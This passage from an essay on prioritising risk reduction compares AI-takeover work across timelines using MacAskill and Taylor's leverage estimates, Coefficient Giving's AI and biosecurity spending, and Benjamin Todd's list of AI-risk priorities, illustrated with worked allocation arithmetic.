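Some people go further and argue that the earliest dates should get most of the effort, because the danger is greatest then and few others are preparing. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor test this argument for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they ask how much good a given effort would do if that date turned out to be right, which they call "leverage". To set priorities, a planner would multiply each date's leverage by its probability.

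The leverage of work to prevent AI from taking control is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people keep. The possible reduction may be larger on a short timeline because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. But a longer timeline gives resources time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor report that effective altruism, the movement that funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25 per cent a year. At those rates, eight more years would multiply its resources by two to six.

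MacAskill and Taylor also made separate, rough estimates of how good the future would be if AI did not take control, on a scale where 1 is a future nearly as good as possible.

| Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both rank 2035 first. They think very fast progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while a long delay would make it more likely that an authoritarian country leads in AI.

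Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of AI takeover by two percentage points if the date is 2027, but by only one point if it is 2035. On Taylor's figures, the work has more leverage for 2027 (2 × 0.21 = 0.42) than for 2035 (1 × 0.27 = 0.27). But if the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for 2035 is the better choice, because weighting its leverage by two gives 2 × 0.27 = 0.54. MacAskill's figures lead to the same choices.

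The best date to plan for depends on what someone has to offer. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once have the most influence if superintelligence arrives soon. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. If progress is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers before superintelligence arrives. For work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour planning for 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if superintelligence arrives later.

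The numbers are weak evidence because the two estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, and MacAskill and Taylor say 2027 might have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The advice to match the work to the person is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the exact values. 2027 is less than a month away, so hardly anyone who still needs years of training can help with the earliest date.

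A short timeline also changes how much of each harm later tools will handle. Powerful AI that arrives early may shorten the wait for repairs. If people could then repair 80 per cent of the losses from cyberattacks instead of 60 per cent, the share of effort for cyberattacks would fall from 24 to 14 per cent. MacAskill and Taylor expect the risk of an AI takeover to be higher when progress is fast, so today's work has more risk to prevent. Both changes favour putting more effort into preventing early permanent harms.

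### Harms that affect each other

The simple rule treats each harm as separate, but preventing one can make another less likely. For example, criminals who break into an AI company could steal a model that helps them design a pathogen. Suppose preventing cyberattacks would also avoid 2 units of loss from pandemics. The remainder for cyberattacks would then rise from 3.2 to 5.2, and their share of effort from 24 to about 34 per cent. Repairable harms can therefore deserve a large share of effort, even from a planner who cares mostly about permanent ones.

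Harms can also reduce each other's stakes. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a pandemic ends humanity before anyone settles space, the stakes of dividing space fairly fall from 10 to 8. Conversely, a fairer division of space makes the future more valuable, which makes it more important to survive the pandemic.

Some projects help with several harms at once. Air filters in public buildings, for example, would slow the spread of an engineered virus and also prevent ordinary flu. When the budget is divided in the best way, an extra unit of specialised effort is worth the same on every harm. A project that is 60 per cent as effective as specialised work on each of two harms is therefore worth 1.2 times as much as a specialised project. Money and political influence are even more flexible. Ord notes that they lose less value through poor foresight, because people can redirect them once they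 know which danger matters most.

### Where the money goes now

Funders generally report their safety spending by subject rather than by whether the harms are permanent, so it can only be roughly compared with the rule. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures for the largest funder of AI safety. The AI row covers technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting more people).

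| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

According to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. About a third of that therefore went to AI, and about 6 per cent went to biosecurity.

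These figures allow a simple check against the rule. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the existential risk over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. If later tools helped equally with both, AI should get three times as much as pandemics. In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on it. This division fits the rule if later tools will handle 10 per cent of the risk from AI and 50 per cent of the risk from pandemics, since

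3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 5.4

Those shares are plausible, because better AI may help people design vaccines, but people can't rely on it to align itself. However, governments also fund biosecurity, and extra money may achieve more in one field than in the other, so that reason alone doesn't show that the division is right.

Spending by other funders is growing quickly too. The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of 11 funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, and some grants appear twice. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, and $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. If either changed its priorities, the field's overall balance would change.

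By comparison, generative AI firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The funders' expected giving for the whole year is less than 1 per cent of that. The comparison leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety, and firms will not spend all the money they raised in a single year. Still, it suggests that the size of the total safety budget may be a bigger problem than how funders divide it. In the example, doubling the budget would help much more than correcting either of the planner's mistakes about how to divide the space.

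### A recent list of priorities

Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) lists 11 priorities for people who want to help. Todd looks for measures that would do good, or at least no harm, on many different views about AI, then picks those that get too little attention for the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. The table groups the priorities by their role in the rule.

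| Role | Todd's priorities |
|---|---|
| Preventing permanent harms that may come early | Alignment and control of AI; a balance of power; security at AI companies; defences against engineered pandemics |
| Gaining time and warning | Independent tests of what AI can do; red lines and an off-switch; preparation for a slowdown |
| Preparing for later problems | Digital minds, space governance and improving futures that are already good |
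| Making later work better | Preparing to use AI for all of this; informing and training more people; improving the list |

Todd puts alignment and control first, partly because people can lose control of a sufficiently powerful AI only once. He also argues that companies will use near-future AI systems to build and align the next generation, so people need confidence in those systems before AI research accelerates. Loss of control thus resembles the pandemic in the example, which gets most of the effort because its harm is both permanent and early.

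The measures for gaining time increase what people can handle before a harm occurs. Todd would like to spread a period of very rapid AI progress over ten years, instead of the 3–12 months he thinks it might take by default. Suppose slower progress gave better defences time to arrive, raising the share of the pandemic's stakes that defences handle from 10 to 20 per cent. That would save 1 unit, as much as removing all the remaining danger posed by an unfair division of space. The planner would have to subtract any losses caused by the delay.

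Todd's figures suggest that later problems get too little effort. He estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his priorities, but only tens of them on later problems. If the numbers were 5,000 and 50, later problems would get 1 per cent of the effort. In the example, giving the division of space so little would be right only if later tools were about 99 per cent likely to handle it. Ord thinks people usually can't be that confident. The rule's 8 per cent would mean 400 people instead of 50. The smaller number could still be right if the stakes are lower than in the example, or if people today can achieve very little on these problems.

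The list has no separate place for ordinary cyberattacks, fraud or job losses, although the example gives a repairable harm 24 per cent of the effort. This is partly because Todd is advising people who could join the field, while the rule describes where everyone's effort should end up. Suppose others already spend 32 units on the pandemic, 2 on the division of space and 26 on cyberattacks, and a new funder has 40 units to add. Cyberattacks already have more than their 24 per cent share of the new total of 100 units, so the new funder should give about 35 units to the pandemic, 5 to the division of space and nothing to cyberattacks.

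This describes much repairable harm reasonably well, because companies pay to protect themselves against losses they would bear, but it fits open-source software poorly. Open-source maintainers often get no pay from the companies that use their code, and they have fallen behind in patching the flaws that Anthropic's models found. A funder who cares mainly about permanent harms could still do well by hiring people to write those patches, since an attacker might use the same flaws to steal a dangerous AI model.
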